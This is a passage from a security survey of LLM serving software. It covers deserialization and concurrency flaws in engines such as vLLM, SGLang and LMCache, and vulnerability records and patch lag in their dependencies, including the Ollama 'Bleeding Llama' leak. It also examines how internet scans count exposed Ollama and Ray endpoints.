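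Other LMCache problems may remain. The day before JFrog's announcement, one GitHub user filed six more reports, alleging among other things that callers could read other customers' cached data without logging in. When The Hacker News covered the reports, the maintainers had not confirmed any and none had a CVE, so they are much weaker evidence than JFrog's finding.

Researchers found the pattern in at least three other engines in 2026:

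- **LightLLM:** versions up to 1.1.0 unpickled messages from unauthenticated callers during disaggregated serving, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026). This engine used WebSocket, a protocol for continuous connections over the web, so the problem isn't specific to ZeroMQ. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) records another critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM from September.
- **KTransformers:** in versions up to 0.5.3, one serving mode opened an unauthenticated ZeroMQ channel on all network interfaces, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026).
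- **LMDeploy:** the late type check affected versions from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*.

These records show that the unsafe pattern is common, but none of them traces the code to another project, so they do not strengthen Oligo's argument about copying.

### Which settings make the flaws reachable

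Most of these flaws are in optional features. A default SGLang server that handles only text opens neither of the vulnerable channels. GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* describes a flaw that affects only servers with an experimental caching option turned on. The vLLM flaw required both the old engine and a model spread over several machines. A copy of LMCache that runs inside a single vLLM process never opens the vulnerable port. Many of the affected features are meant for large installations, so a company with a cluster of servers is more likely to have needed them than a student with one GPU.

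When the feature is on, the network settings determine who can reach it. LMCache's server listens only on the loopback interface by default. But operators use the multiprocess mode partly to share a cache between machines, which requires an address that other machines can reach. LMCache's own Kubernetes example listened on every interface, so an operator could have opened the channel by copying it, as with Ray's installation templates. The developers changed the example deployments in version 0.5.6 to listen only on the loopback interface.

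Severity scores account for these settings inconsistently. JFrog's score of 9.8 for LMCache applies to a server that other machines can reach, and Orca's 9.8 for each of SGLang's two network flaws assumes that the affected feature is on. vLLM's flaw scored 8.0, partly because the attacker must already be on a neighbouring network and have some access. Llama Stack's flaw has been scored both 6.3 and 9.3. An operator can learn more from checking whether the feature is on and which address it listens on than from comparing scores.

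### From a flaw in the code to an exposed server

An audit can prove that a flaw exists, particularly when researchers demonstrate an attack and developers confirm it. It can't show how many operators turned on the affected feature or whether anyone attacked them. Oligo tried to go further by searching the internet for ZeroMQ's distinctive greeting, and found thousands of exposed channels. It said some clearly belonged to working inference servers but did not say how many. Much other software also uses ZeroMQ, and the greeting doesn't indicate whether the program behind it uses pickle. The search therefore found at most thousands of vulnerable engines, and possibly far fewer.

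There is even less evidence of attacks. Orca had seen nobody exploiting the SGLang flaws when it published its findings. CISA adds a short assessment to many CVE records, and for SGLang's image-module flaw it noted only that demonstration code existed. For vLLM's flaw, it recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack. CISA made both assessments on the day the flaws became public, so they don't rule out later attacks. Internal channels also tend to produce fewer logs than a web server, and JFrog's advisory gave LMCache's operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked them.

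### Testing running servers with generated requests

Reading code works well for finding pickle calls, because a researcher can search for the function's name, but less well for finding faults that appear only when several requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults in vLLM and SGLang by fuzzing, which means sending a program many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, often by corrupting it, whereas the paper's tool, GRIEF, sends valid requests and varies their timing and combination.

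Each test is a schedule of events, such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. GRIEF runs the schedule on a live server and records delays, errors and KV cache use. It then changes the schedule by moving, adding or removing events, or by joining parts of two schedules. It keeps the versions that put the server under unusual strain and changes them again.

Failures are hard to recognise because a language model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt even when nothing is wrong. When an output looks suspicious, GRIEF runs the schedule again with the model set to choose its most likely token each time. If the answer changes, GRIEF finds the first token that differs and compares the probabilities of the two versions. It discards the case if the probabilities are nearly equal, which suggests harmless variation, but a large gap suggests that something in the server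 altered the result.

The researchers tested each engine for eight hours with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers confirmed ten and two received CVEs. The breakdown by type covers only 13 of the 15:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another's data | 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 |
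| One request slows down the others | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| The server crashes or stops responding | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

The corruption flaws are the most worrying because nothing appears to go wrong. In one experiment, the researchers had a larger model, Qwen3-8B, solve maths problems alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw. The trigger changed some answers to fluent but wrong ones, and the server reported no error. The normal request didn't change any answers this way. When the researchers used three unrelated texts as the trigger, each affected problem produced exactly the same wrong answer every time. An attacker could therefore spoil other people's answers but apparently couldn't control their content.

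To measure slowdowns in vLLM, the researchers ran eight ordinary clients and one attacker that never had more than one request in progress. Before the attack, the ordinary clients typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. During 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received a first token, with a typical wait of 18.8 seconds. Performance returned to normal when the attacker stopped. The researchers traced the problem to the engine's central process, which repeatedly stopped running, delaying every client at once.

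GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. It involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model for a particular use. Requests that were harmless on their own together made the scheduler lose track of which adapters were loaded, and the server shut down. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs just before it showed mostly normal activity. An operator without GRIEF's record of the schedule would have had trouble finding the cause.

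These numbers don't estimate how many flaws the two engines contain, because the tests were short and a longer run or a different model might find others. The reported types do not include pickle flaws, which is unsurprising because GRIEF acted as an ordinary client using only documented endpoints and so would not have sent messages to the engines' internal channels.

The attacker's position also changes which defences work. A firewall around the internal channels stops outsiders from exploiting a pickle flaw, even on an unpatched server. It doesn't block attacks on the flaws GRIEF found, because the harmful requests arrive through the same endpoint as everyone else's. Anyone could send them to an unauthenticated endpoint. Requiring a login would limit the attack to account holders, but there could still be many of them on a server shared between customers.

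## Vulnerability records: known flaws that stay unpatched in serving software and its dependencies

Once a flaw like those GRIEF found has a CVE, anyone can look up which versions contain it. Operators use these records to decide what to update, attackers can use them to choose targets, and researchers use them to estimate how much vulnerable software is in use. The records cover far more software than an audit can, but they describe software versions, and whether an attacker can exploit a particular server also depends on how its operator has configured it.

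### Which components have the most recorded flaws

Wang and colleagues took their 529 flaws from about 75 popular projects, using reports from January 2023 to October 2024. Two researchers labelled the reports separately, and a third settled disagreements. After a training session, the two labellers reached a kappa score of 0.91. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

Path traversal was the most common single type, with 130 cases. In this type of flaw, a caller can supply a file name that leads outside the folder they are allowed to access. Unsafe deserialization accounted for 27 cases and SSRF for 25. Another 28 arose because a program used a model's output without checking it, for example by running code that a malicious prompt had led the model to write.

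| Component | Recorded flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interfaces and other applications | 210 | 39.7% |
| Logging and operations tools, such as MLflow | 124 | 23.4% |
| Training frameworks | 67 | 12.7% |
| Frameworks that link several model calls | 33 | 6.2% |
| Model serving | 21 | 4.0% |
| Data indexing | 21 | 4.0% |
| Gateways | 10 | 1.9% |
| Model inference | 7 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36 | 6.8% |

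Serving, inference and gateway software together had only 38 of the 529 flaws, about 7%. This doesn't mean they are safer than chat interfaces, because the data relies on one bug-bounty site and the collection ended before researchers published most of the vLLM and SGLang flaws described above. GitLab's list for vLLM alone has 25 advisories from after mid-June 2026, more than Wang and colleagues found in nine serving projects over nearly two years. Closer scrutiny probably explains some of that increase.

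Only 65 of the flaws (12.3%) concerned access control. That figure is a poor measure of how many servers lack a login, because developers who leave authentication out on purpose don't usually request a CVE for it. Ollama's open API, for example, is documented behaviour. Ray's disputed CVE is an exception.

### Fixes that did not work

Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of the 529 flaws. They read the code changes and the developers' discussions, and judged 24 of the fixes (8%) ineffective. Those 24 led to 34 further recorded vulnerabilities. The true failure rate is probably higher, since a bad fix became known only if somebody found a way around it and reported it.

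MLflow checked file paths to stop callers from deleting files outside the intended folder, but the check missed forbidden characters written as numeric codes, which web addresses allow. The developers released a patch. The patched code still decoded some paths more than once, so a path that an attacker had encoded twice could get through, and the project needed a second CVE.

LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data, ran Python code that a model had written. After a researcher showed that a malicious prompt could make it run harmful code, the developers blocked code containing certain patterns, including underscores in names. Attackers could get around this by prompting the model for harmful code without underscores. In both projects, the developers tried to recognise bad input, so an attacker needed to find only one form they hadn't thought of.

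Operators who installed MLflow's first patch had to keep following the project's advisories and update again to stay safe, even though they had good reason to think the problem was over.

### How a version becomes "affected"

A vulnerability record normally gives a range of affected versions, from the first that contains the flaw up to, but not including, the first that fixes it. A scanner identifies the version a server is running and checks whether it falls within that range. Wang and colleagues used this method to arrive at their figure of 45.6% of exposed services. Matching versions doesn't require attacking anyone, so researchers can do it for tens of thousands of services.

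The end of the range of affected versions is usually easy to establish because the developers know which release contains their fix. To find the start, somebody has to search the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. If nobody has done so, the database may list every earlier release as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the record for a memory leak in Ollama, marks the introducing change as unknown and lists every release back to 0.0.1, though some early releases may not contain the faulty code. It also lists three test releases of 0.17.1, the version with the fix, because test releases count as earlier than the final one. One or more of them may already include the fix.

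Matching can flag a safe server for other reasons. Some software distributors copy a security fix into an older version and keep the old version number, so a scanner that reads only the number will report a flaw that is no longer there. A flaw may also be in a feature the operator never turned on, as with most of the pickle flaws, or a proxy may block the vulnerable route.

Other errors make a vulnerable server look safe. The server may not report its version, or the vulnerability record may list the wrong range of affected versions, as GitHub's entry for Ray did. Scanners also miss vulnerable code copied from other projects, as in ShadowMQ, and flaws that have no CVE yet. If an operator installs a new version but forgets to restart the server, the old one keeps running, even though a check of the installed files finds the new version.

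The 45.6% figure therefore counts services running a version with a listed flaw, not services an attacker could have taken over. Some of the counted services would have been safe because of their settings, and some of the remaining 54.4% would have had flaws that the records missed. Version matching alone can't show which group was larger.

### Old dependencies in language-model repositories

A serving program depends on other software packages, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They collected the code repositories of 52 open-source language models and found that the code used 482 Python packages, 94 of them part of Python itself. A database run by the security company Snyk listed 890 vulnerabilities in these packages.

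The 890 reports include flaws in any version of the packages, whether or not a repository used that version. The machine-learning framework TensorFlow, the website framework Django and the server-administration tool Ansible account for 632 of them. TensorFlow had 200 of the 239 new reports in 2021, the peak year. The total therefore mainly reflects how many flaws people have found in a few large packages.

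The researchers read the repositories' dependency files, which list the packages to install and often the permitted versions. They report that 75.8% of the repositories with such a file listed at least one vulnerable version. The paper's overview counts 30 of these repositories, but 75.8% of 30 is not a whole number. The results section counts 33 and says that 25 had a vulnerable entry, which does give 75.8%. If the total were 30 and 25 still had vulnerable entries, the share would be 83.3%, so either count gives a large majority of a small sample.

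The other repositories had no dependency file to check, so they count as neither safe nor vulnerable.

Of the individual entries in these files, 23.2% permitted a vulnerable version. The share was 19.8% for entries that named one exact version and 28.5% for those that allowed a range. Liu and colleagues conclude that ranges increase the security risk, but their method makes ranges look worse than they are. They counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, even when a new installation would normally get a later, repaired one. An exact entry excludes later versions. For example, StarCoder's file specified version 4.28.1 of Transformers, a popular library for loading and running models. Anyone who followed the file would install that version, with its known flaws, even after the developers had fixed them in a later one.

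Only nine of the 52 repositories (17.3%) had merged a change that dealt with a vulnerability. Those nine merged 100 such changes, 79 of which updated the version of a dependency. Half of the updates came within 11 days of the release of a safe version, and the slowest took 502 days.

The eleven-day median can make patching look quicker than it is, because it excludes repositories whose maintainers never updated a vulnerable package. The 17.3% figure, on the other hand, may be too low, because the search used words such as "vulnerability" and "CVE" and would have missed maintainers who updated their packages routinely without mentioning security.

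The study's other long delay is a median of 56.2 months between the first flawed release and public disclosure. This isn't patch lag, because operators can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has found. In 68.9% of cases, developers had released a fix before disclosure, so an operator who installed every update promptly would already have been safe from those flaws. In another 28% the fix came later, typically after 25 days, and the remaining 3.1% never received one.

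### From a listed version to an exploitable server

For an attack to work, the server must run the faulty code and the attacker must be able to send it the right input. A dependency file doesn't show whether either condition holds, or even whether anyone has installed the software, because many research repositories exist mainly to accompany a paper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured potential exposure and that a model's code may never call the vulnerable function.

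In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022), Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues tested how much of the software in a container runs. In each of 15 containers for training, tuning and serving models with TensorFlow and PyTorch, they ran a typical task, recorded every file the container opened, and treated the rest as unnecessary. The unnecessary files held between 66% and 99% of each container's known vulnerabilities. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) cites a similar result for ordinary software, in which 73.3% of programs with outdated packages did not use the vulnerable code.

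These results suggest that most scanner alerts concern code the server doesn't use in normal operation. But an attacker can send input that no ordinary user would. For example, researchers used a malicious video to reach the rarely needed JPEG2000 decoder in vLLM's video software. An intruder who has broken in can also use any program left in the container.

Removing unused files deals with both problems, but it can also delete files that are needed. Zhang and colleagues first tried DockerSlim, which broke the containers by deleting GPU libraries they needed. They had to modify a second tool, Cimplifier, before it could handle the more complex tasks. Even a careful removal may delete the files for a feature that customers will need later if the test task never uses that feature.

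Rankings of dangerous packages, like raw alerts, don't show whether a server is likely to use the vulnerable code. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 854 machine-learning repositories and found clusters of vulnerabilities around certain libraries, without effective ways of passing on the fixes. The dependencies it lists as the most severe include TensorFlow, the image library Pillow and the text editor Vim. An inference server might well use Pillow to process a stranger's picture, but it would rarely have a reason to run Vim.

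### Why updates come late

Late updates are common in all kinds of software. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a study of 4,600 projects in which 81.5% had outdated dependencies. The catalogue distinguishes *time lag* and *version lag*, which measure how far behind an installation is, from *security lag*, which exists only if a newer version fixes a known vulnerability. A server that is one day behind can therefore have a more serious security lag than one that is a year behind.

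**Pinned versions.** Pinning a dependency means naming the one version that a program may use. According to *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), a study of Java packages, pinning gives everyone who installs the program the same software and prevents a change in somebody else's package from suddenly breaking it. But the developer has to keep the pin up to date. If a researcher pins 20 packages so that others can reproduce an experiment, and then moves to another project, those 20 pins will go out of date.

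Changing a pin can also cause a conflict, because one package may need an old version of a library while another needs a new one. *PyPitfall* (2025) describes a Python package with 49 dependencies in a chain 22 levels deep, where the conflicting requirement could be in software the developer has never heard of. The developer must then choose between keeping the outdated version and risking a breakage.

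The 2021 survey reports that developers using npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, typically adopted a new release of a dependency seven to nine months after it appeared. The delay in Liu and colleagues' study was far shorter, at 11 days, but that figure covers completed updates that mentioned a vulnerability, whereas the npm figure covers ordinary releases.

AI coding assistants may be causing more projects to pin old library versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the versions that language models specify when they write code. In 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, the models specified at least one version with a known CVE, and most of those CVEs were already public when the model's training data ended. For 95.11% of the vulnerable choices, every release in the same major version series had at least one CVE, so the developer would have had to move to a new major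 version, where maintainers usually make incompatible changes. This test is strict, because a single minor CVE was enough to disqualify a release.

**GPU drivers and libraries.** Machine-learning frameworks use NVIDIA GPUs through CUDA software, which depends in turn on the driver and the hardware. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (2022) notes that each version of TensorFlow works only with certain versions of these components. In one case, a developer installed a TensorFlow release that required a GPU of capability level 3.0 or higher, but the developer's card was at level 2.1, so the software didn't recognise it.

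An operator in that position can't install a security fix that comes only with the newer release unless they buy a new card. On a shared cluster, a driver update may also require all users to stop work and check their programs. The case shows how hardware can block an update altogether, but not how many operators are affected or how long they usually wait.

**Large containers.** Zhang and colleagues found that popular machine-learning containers were at least ten times the size of general-purpose ones. One TensorFlow image was a 2.67 GB compressed download. Unnecessary files made up as much as 80% of a container and increased setup time by up to 370%. The extra time matters to a company that starts hundreds of copies a day, but a lab with one server only waits longer for a download, which can't explain a delay of several months in patching.

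How people build containers probably matters more than the containers' size. A container image consists of layers, each added on top of somebody else's work, and the TensorFlow image had 39. A flaw in a lower layer passes to every image built on it. An operator who uses a ready-made image has to wait for its publisher to rebuild it or learn to rebuild it themselves.

People who run models may postpone security updates because they fear changing the results. *Towards Compatibly Mitigating Technical Lag in Maven Projects* (2025) warns that an upgrade can stop a program from building, make it fail while running or change its output. Changed output is a particular problem for a model server because the new answers may look as plausible as the old ones. A hospital that has tested a model on its own records would have to repeat at least some of those tests after an update. The evidence that this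 fear delays updates is thin, because the warning is a general one from research on Java and doesn't establish how often people who run models postpone security updates for this reason.

Sometimes the delay has a simpler explanation: nobody told the operator that the update contained a security fix.

### The Ollama memory leak

CVE-2026-7482, known as Bleeding Llama, affects Ollama versions before 0.17.1. Ollama can convert an uploaded model to a more compact number format. The model file lists the size of its data, and older versions did not check that size against the data actually present. If the listed size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into its own memory and saved those contents as part of the new model. An attacker could then use Ollama's normal upload function to send the model to their own server.

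Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, reports in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the stolen memory could contain other users' prompts, system prompts, API keys and other environment variables. An attacker needed no login. The dates below come mainly from Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Dor Attias, a researcher at Cyera, reports the flaw to Ollama |
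| 25 February | Ollama provides a fix and asks Attias to request the CVE |
| 26 February | Attias warns Ollama that operators will remain exposed unless it labels the fix as a security update |
| 2 March | Attias's side asks MITRE, which administers the CVE system, for an identifier and gets no reply |
| 26 March | A second request to MITRE also gets no reply |
| 26 April | Attias turns to Echo, another organisation that can assign CVEs |
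| 28 April | Echo assigns the CVE |
| 1 or 4 May | The record becomes public (Indusface gives the earlier date, OSV the later) |
| 5 May | Cyera publishes its advisory |

*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) confirms that version 0.17.1 came out on 25 February and that its release notes did not mention security. For about the next nine weeks, scanners that relied on CVEs had nothing to match. A company could have scanned its network in April, found no sign of the flaw and still had a server that leaked memory to outsiders. Qualys released a check for its customers on 11 May, 75 days after version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw (*Ollama Heap Out-of-bounds Read Vulnerability Leads to Remote Process Memory Leak (CVE-2026-7482)*, 2026).

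Maintainers sometimes have a good reason to keep quiet about a security fix, because announcing it alerts attackers before most people have updated. That reason is weaker for open-source software, where a determined attacker may learn about the flaw by reading the code change while ordinary operators remain unaware. Operators who installed every Ollama release were protected anyway, but those who updated only when they saw a security reason, a common and fairly sensible policy for a working server, were left exposed.

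It is unclear how many servers were still vulnerable after May. Cyera's estimate of about 300,000 exposed Ollama servers doesn't separate patched from unpatched ones. NewMaxx gives no count but says versions from 2025 were still common, because Ollama releases updates so often that people get used to falling behind. Nobody had publicly confirmed an attack by 10 May, but this is weak evidence that none had occurred, because the leak doesn't crash the server or produce an error in its logs.

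The published descriptions also differ on how easy the flaw was to reach. Cyera states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. OSV lists the loopback address as the default, which matches Ollama's documentation, and adds that many operators change it. Cyera rates the flaw's severity 9.1, OSV rates it 8.8 under a newer scoring system, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* rates it "Important".

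On Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically by default, which should have shortened the patch lag for many desktop users. But the updater didn't check who had signed a download, and it let the update server influence where the file was saved. An attacker who could interfere with the connection could plant a program that ran every time the user logged in. No fix had been published by 10 May, so NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic downloads, which meant they had to remember to install security fixes by hand.

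CERT/CC had published a similar flaw in the same part of Ollama, CVE-2026-5757, and it was unclear whether version 0.17.1 also fixed it. The update didn't add a login to the API, and it couldn't recover anything an attacker had already copied. NewMaxx therefore told operators to restrict network access before updating, and to replace every key that had been on an exposed server.

### Outdated packages and malicious ones

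These records describe mistakes in genuine software. Sometimes, however, an attacker takes control of how a project publishes its packages and releases a harmful version under the project's name. NewMaxx lists two such compromises in April 2026, one of the PyPI package for Lightning, a framework for training models, and one of Xinference, which serves them.

Upgrading to the newest version is normally the safest choice for an outdated package, but it can install malware if the package has been compromised. The attacker doesn't have to find the server or get past its login, because the operator installs the harmful code. Keeping the server off the public internet therefore won't prevent the infection, although limits on outgoing connections may stop the malware from sending stolen data. Installing the next version is not enough to recover from such an infection, and the operator also has to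 remove the compromised package, look for anything it left behind and replace the credentials it could have read.

An exact pin blocks malicious new releases but also preserves old flaws, because nothing changes until somebody edits the file. Waiting a few days before installing any new release could give others time to discover malware, but it could also leave operators exposed when the release contains an urgent fix. Attackers were exploiting LMDeploy's image-loading flaw within about 12 hours of its advisory. A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary releases and install security fixes at once. This works only if maintainers identify which releases contain security fixes, and an operator who followed this policy would have treated Ollama 0.17.1 as an ordinary release.

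## Internet scans: how many serving endpoints are open

Vulnerability records describe software versions and don't show how many servers a stranger could reach, so researchers scan the internet to count them. Their totals for Ollama alone differ by a factor of more than 200. The security group Cisco Talos found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in a quick search, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online*. In May 2026, NewMaxx reported Cyera's estimate of roughly 300,000. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted and how it checked.

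### How a scan finds and identifies a server

A computer on the internet has an IP address, and each program that accepts connections on it uses a numbered port. The older type of address, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanning company to try them all. A scan has up to three stages:

1. The scanner tries to connect to ports at each address and records which ones accept the connection.
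2. It compares the reply with known features of each product, such as the title of its web page, a line in the response or the port it normally uses.
3. It sends a request without credentials and checks whether the server carries it out.

The first two stages establish that a service is exposed. Researchers need the third stage to find out whether the service is an open endpoint, and many published counts omit that stage.

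Research teams often use a search index for the first two stages. FOFA, Shodan and Censys scan the internet continuously and let customers search the results. Hou and colleagues found their 320,102 services by searching FOFA for the features of 15 products. They checked some results by hand and refined the searches, but contacted only a small sample of the services they counted.

Each stage can introduce errors. A scanner that tries only a product's usual port will miss servers on other ports. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on other ports, and the company suspects that some operators chose unusual ports to hide their servers. IPv6 addresses are too numerous to try one by one. Page titles can also mislead, because a login page or an abandoned test page may have the same title as a working server.

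### What researchers can test

The owners of these servers have not agreed to take part in a study, so no responsible researcher would delete a model to check whether a stranger can, even though that is the surest test. Every team therefore has to limit its testing, and different teams have set different limits.

The security company Rapid7 ran one of the more cautious scans on 10 November 2026. It read the list of models on each open server but sent no prompts, as described in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Censys went further and asked every listed model two questions, one about its purpose and one about its prompt. Generating the answers used a little of the owners' computing time. Some answers repeated what looked like the operator's private instructions to the model, and Censys published a few examples.

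Hou and colleagues state that they sent only read-only requests, did not try to get past any login, and tested only samples, partly to avoid burdening the servers. Yet they report how often Ollama's endpoints for deleting, copying and creating models responded, and they don't explain how a read-only request could test these. A request to delete a nonexistent model would do no harm, but the error it returned would be only indirect evidence that a real deletion would have worked.

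### The main counts

In the longest study, *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS (the research group of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys tracked Ollama servers for 293 days. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) also covers Ollama. Two broader counts include many kinds of AI software. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Censys's figures for 44 products, and *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by the company Mysterium VPN.

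| Date | Source | Count | What it includes | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | 320,102 | Index entries for 15 products, 155,423 of them for Ollama | Requests without credentials to samples of 13 products |
| September 2025 | Censys | 10,600 | Ollama hosts on one day, without likely decoys | Two prompts; about 1,500 hosts answered at least one |
| 293 days | SentinelLABS | 175,108 | All Ollama hosts seen during the period, about 23,000 of them persistent | Repeated scans that read model details |
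| February 2026 | LeakIX | 12,269 | Ollama servers | Access without authentication |
| July 2026 | Pogorelec | 267,915 | IP addresses with any of 44 AI-related products | Exposure only |
| September 2026 | Paganini | 36,769 | AI endpoints of various kinds | Check for an HTTP login, which 2% had |
| 10 November 2026 | Cornelißen | 7,675 | Open Ollama servers | Model list read, no prompts sent |

LeakIX's 12,269 and Rapid7's 7,675 came from different scanners, so the drop doesn't show that operators closed their servers during 2026. Mysterium's 2% covers HTTP logins, which the web server itself checks, and might leave out programs that display their own login page. The proportion of endpoints that would have let a stranger in could therefore be well below 98%.

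The scans also don't establish who runs these servers. In LeakIX's scan, the networks with the most servers belong to Amazon and the hosting companies Hetzner, OVH and Contabo, but those four account for only 4,097 of the 12,269 servers, about a third. LeakIX concludes from this ranking that the servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks", though hobbyists rent cloud machines too. SentinelLABS put 56% of its hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts differently, 32% were on the networks of large cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. It could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

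### Why the totals differ

The length of a study greatly affects how many hosts it counts. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at any time in 293 days, and it saw 36% of them exactly once. A laptop exposed for an afternoon counts as much as a server that ran throughout the study. The addresses of home internet connections also tend to change, so one computer could appear as several hosts.

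In the SentinelLABS study, the 13% of hosts seen most often, about 23,000, each appeared in more than 100 observations and together produced nearly 76% of the total. Censys found a similar number of hosts, 21,100, in its one-day snapshot before it removed suspected decoys. Both studies may have counted much the same long-running servers, with SentinelLABS's total about eight times higher because it also included hosts that were online only some of the time.

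Indexes can also list the same machine many times, so counting each entry as a separate machine produces an overcount. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single domain that led to two IP addresses. They attribute such clusters to ready-made containers and automated set-up scripts. Entries can also be out of date, because a server may have shut down since the scanning company last contacted it.

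Scanners can also mistake *honeypots*, decoy servers that security companies run to record what attackers do, for real servers. Censys suspected honeypots because more than half of the 21,100 Ollama hosts it found were on one Amazon network, and over 70% of those ran at least 49 services each. At Hetzner, the next largest network, no host ran more than 26. Few people would run 49 services on the machine that hosts their language model, but a decoy that imitates many products would appear to run that many.

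To exclude decoys, Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which halved its total to 10,600. The cut-off is crude because it keeps any decoy that imitates only Ollama and drops any genuine machine with many services. Even so, the effect is large enough to cast doubt on counts without such a filter. SentinelLABS does not describe one, and since decoys usually run continuously, they are probably more common in its persistent group than among the hosts that appeared once. Hou and colleagues do not describe a filter either, and Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services they found, more than any other company.

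### Oligo's figure for Ray

The same questions apply to Oligo's figure of 230,000 exposed Ray servers. It could include repeated entries, clusters that no longer exist, and decoys, which security companies had a reason to set up once attacks on Ray became known. If every entry were a separate working cluster that accepted jobs from strangers, an enormous amount of computing power would have been stolen or open to theft.

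Hou and colleagues found only 365 entries for Ray Serve in April 2025, and just one of the 188 they sampled responded. This doesn't refute Oligo, because a search for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models, would miss clusters used for training and those that expose only the dashboard.

Testing Ray clusters would be harder than testing Ollama servers. The direct way to test whether a cluster accepts jobs is to submit one, which means running code on someone else's machines. A researcher could instead read a page that the dashboard normally shows only to users. Without at least that check and a filter for decoys, the 230,000 figure counts services that look like Ray from the outside.

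### From a sample to a total

Hou and colleagues contacted 384 of their 155,423 Ollama entries, and 309 responded to at least some requests without credentials. They chose the sample size to keep the margin of error within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is widest when half the servers respond, and the standard formula for that case gives a sample size of 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or about 384.

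The observed share was 309 ÷ 384, or 80.5%, which is further from one half, so the actual margin is a little smaller:

1.96 × √(0.805 × 0.195 ÷ 384) ≈ 0.040

The 95% interval for the 80.5% figure runs from about 76% to 84%. Multiplying 80.5% by 155,423 gives about 125,000 open Ollama servers, with a range of roughly 119,000 to 131,000, but this extrapolation may not be reliable.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It describes the share of *index entries* that would have responded, and a larger sample would narrow it without making the entries any more likely to be separate, genuine servers. Suppose that half the entries were decoys, the proportion that Censys removed from its own count five months later, and that every decoy responded. The sample would then contain about 192 decoys and 192 real servers, and 117 of the real servers would have responded. Scaled to the whole index,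 that gives some 47,000 real servers that responded, fewer than half the original estimate, before removing any duplicates. The decoy share is only illustrative, since FOFA and Censys have different indexes, but the result is far outside the interval.

### Responding and generating text

A server that responds to one request may not do everything a stranger asks. Hou and colleagues tested Ollama's endpoints separately:

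| What the endpoint does | Servers that responded (of 384) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| List the stored models | 289 | 75.3% |
| Download a model | 256 | 66.7% |
| Generate text | 220 | 57.3% |
| Delete a model | 109 | 28.4% |
| Create a model | 33 | 8.6% |
| Report the software version | 9 | 2.3% |

Only 57% responded at the text-generation endpoint, so 80% overestimates the share that would have let a stranger use a model for free. A server can list models and still fail to run them, for example because it has too little memory.

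The low figures at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues suggest that operators had restricted these endpoints. An operator could do this with a proxy, but Ollama itself has no login for individual endpoints, and an operator would have little reason to hide the version number while leaving the text generator open. Some requests may have failed because they were malformed or named a model that wasn't there. If so, the table understates what a more persistent outsider could have done.

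Censys ran a stricter test, sending two questions to each model and recording the answers. Of its 10,600 hosts, 1,122 answered both questions and 447 answered only one, about 15% altogether. That share may be too low, because Censys could not tell how many of the other hosts had timed out. The result is better evidence that strangers could use a model, but a convincing decoy could also have answered. The text of the answers doesn't show whether they came from decoys. The largest group of similar replies, 9% of the total, was a standard introduction from the model DeepSeek-R1, which a real server would also give.

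### Exposed products that rarely respond

In the same study, only 10 of the 362 sampled vLLM services responded, as did only 2 of the 381 sampled services for Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama. The 95% interval for vLLM's response rate is about 1.5% to 5%, so chance can't explain the difference from Ollama.

To explain Open WebUI's result, Hou and colleagues suggest that either only the page was exposed or the server behind it was better protected. Both are plausible. An index lists the service as soon as its web page loads, even if visitors need an account to go further. vLLM's optional key may account for part of its low rate, but so may duplicate entries, since the study names vLLM among the products that appear repeatedly in the clusters with thousands of services on a few addresses.

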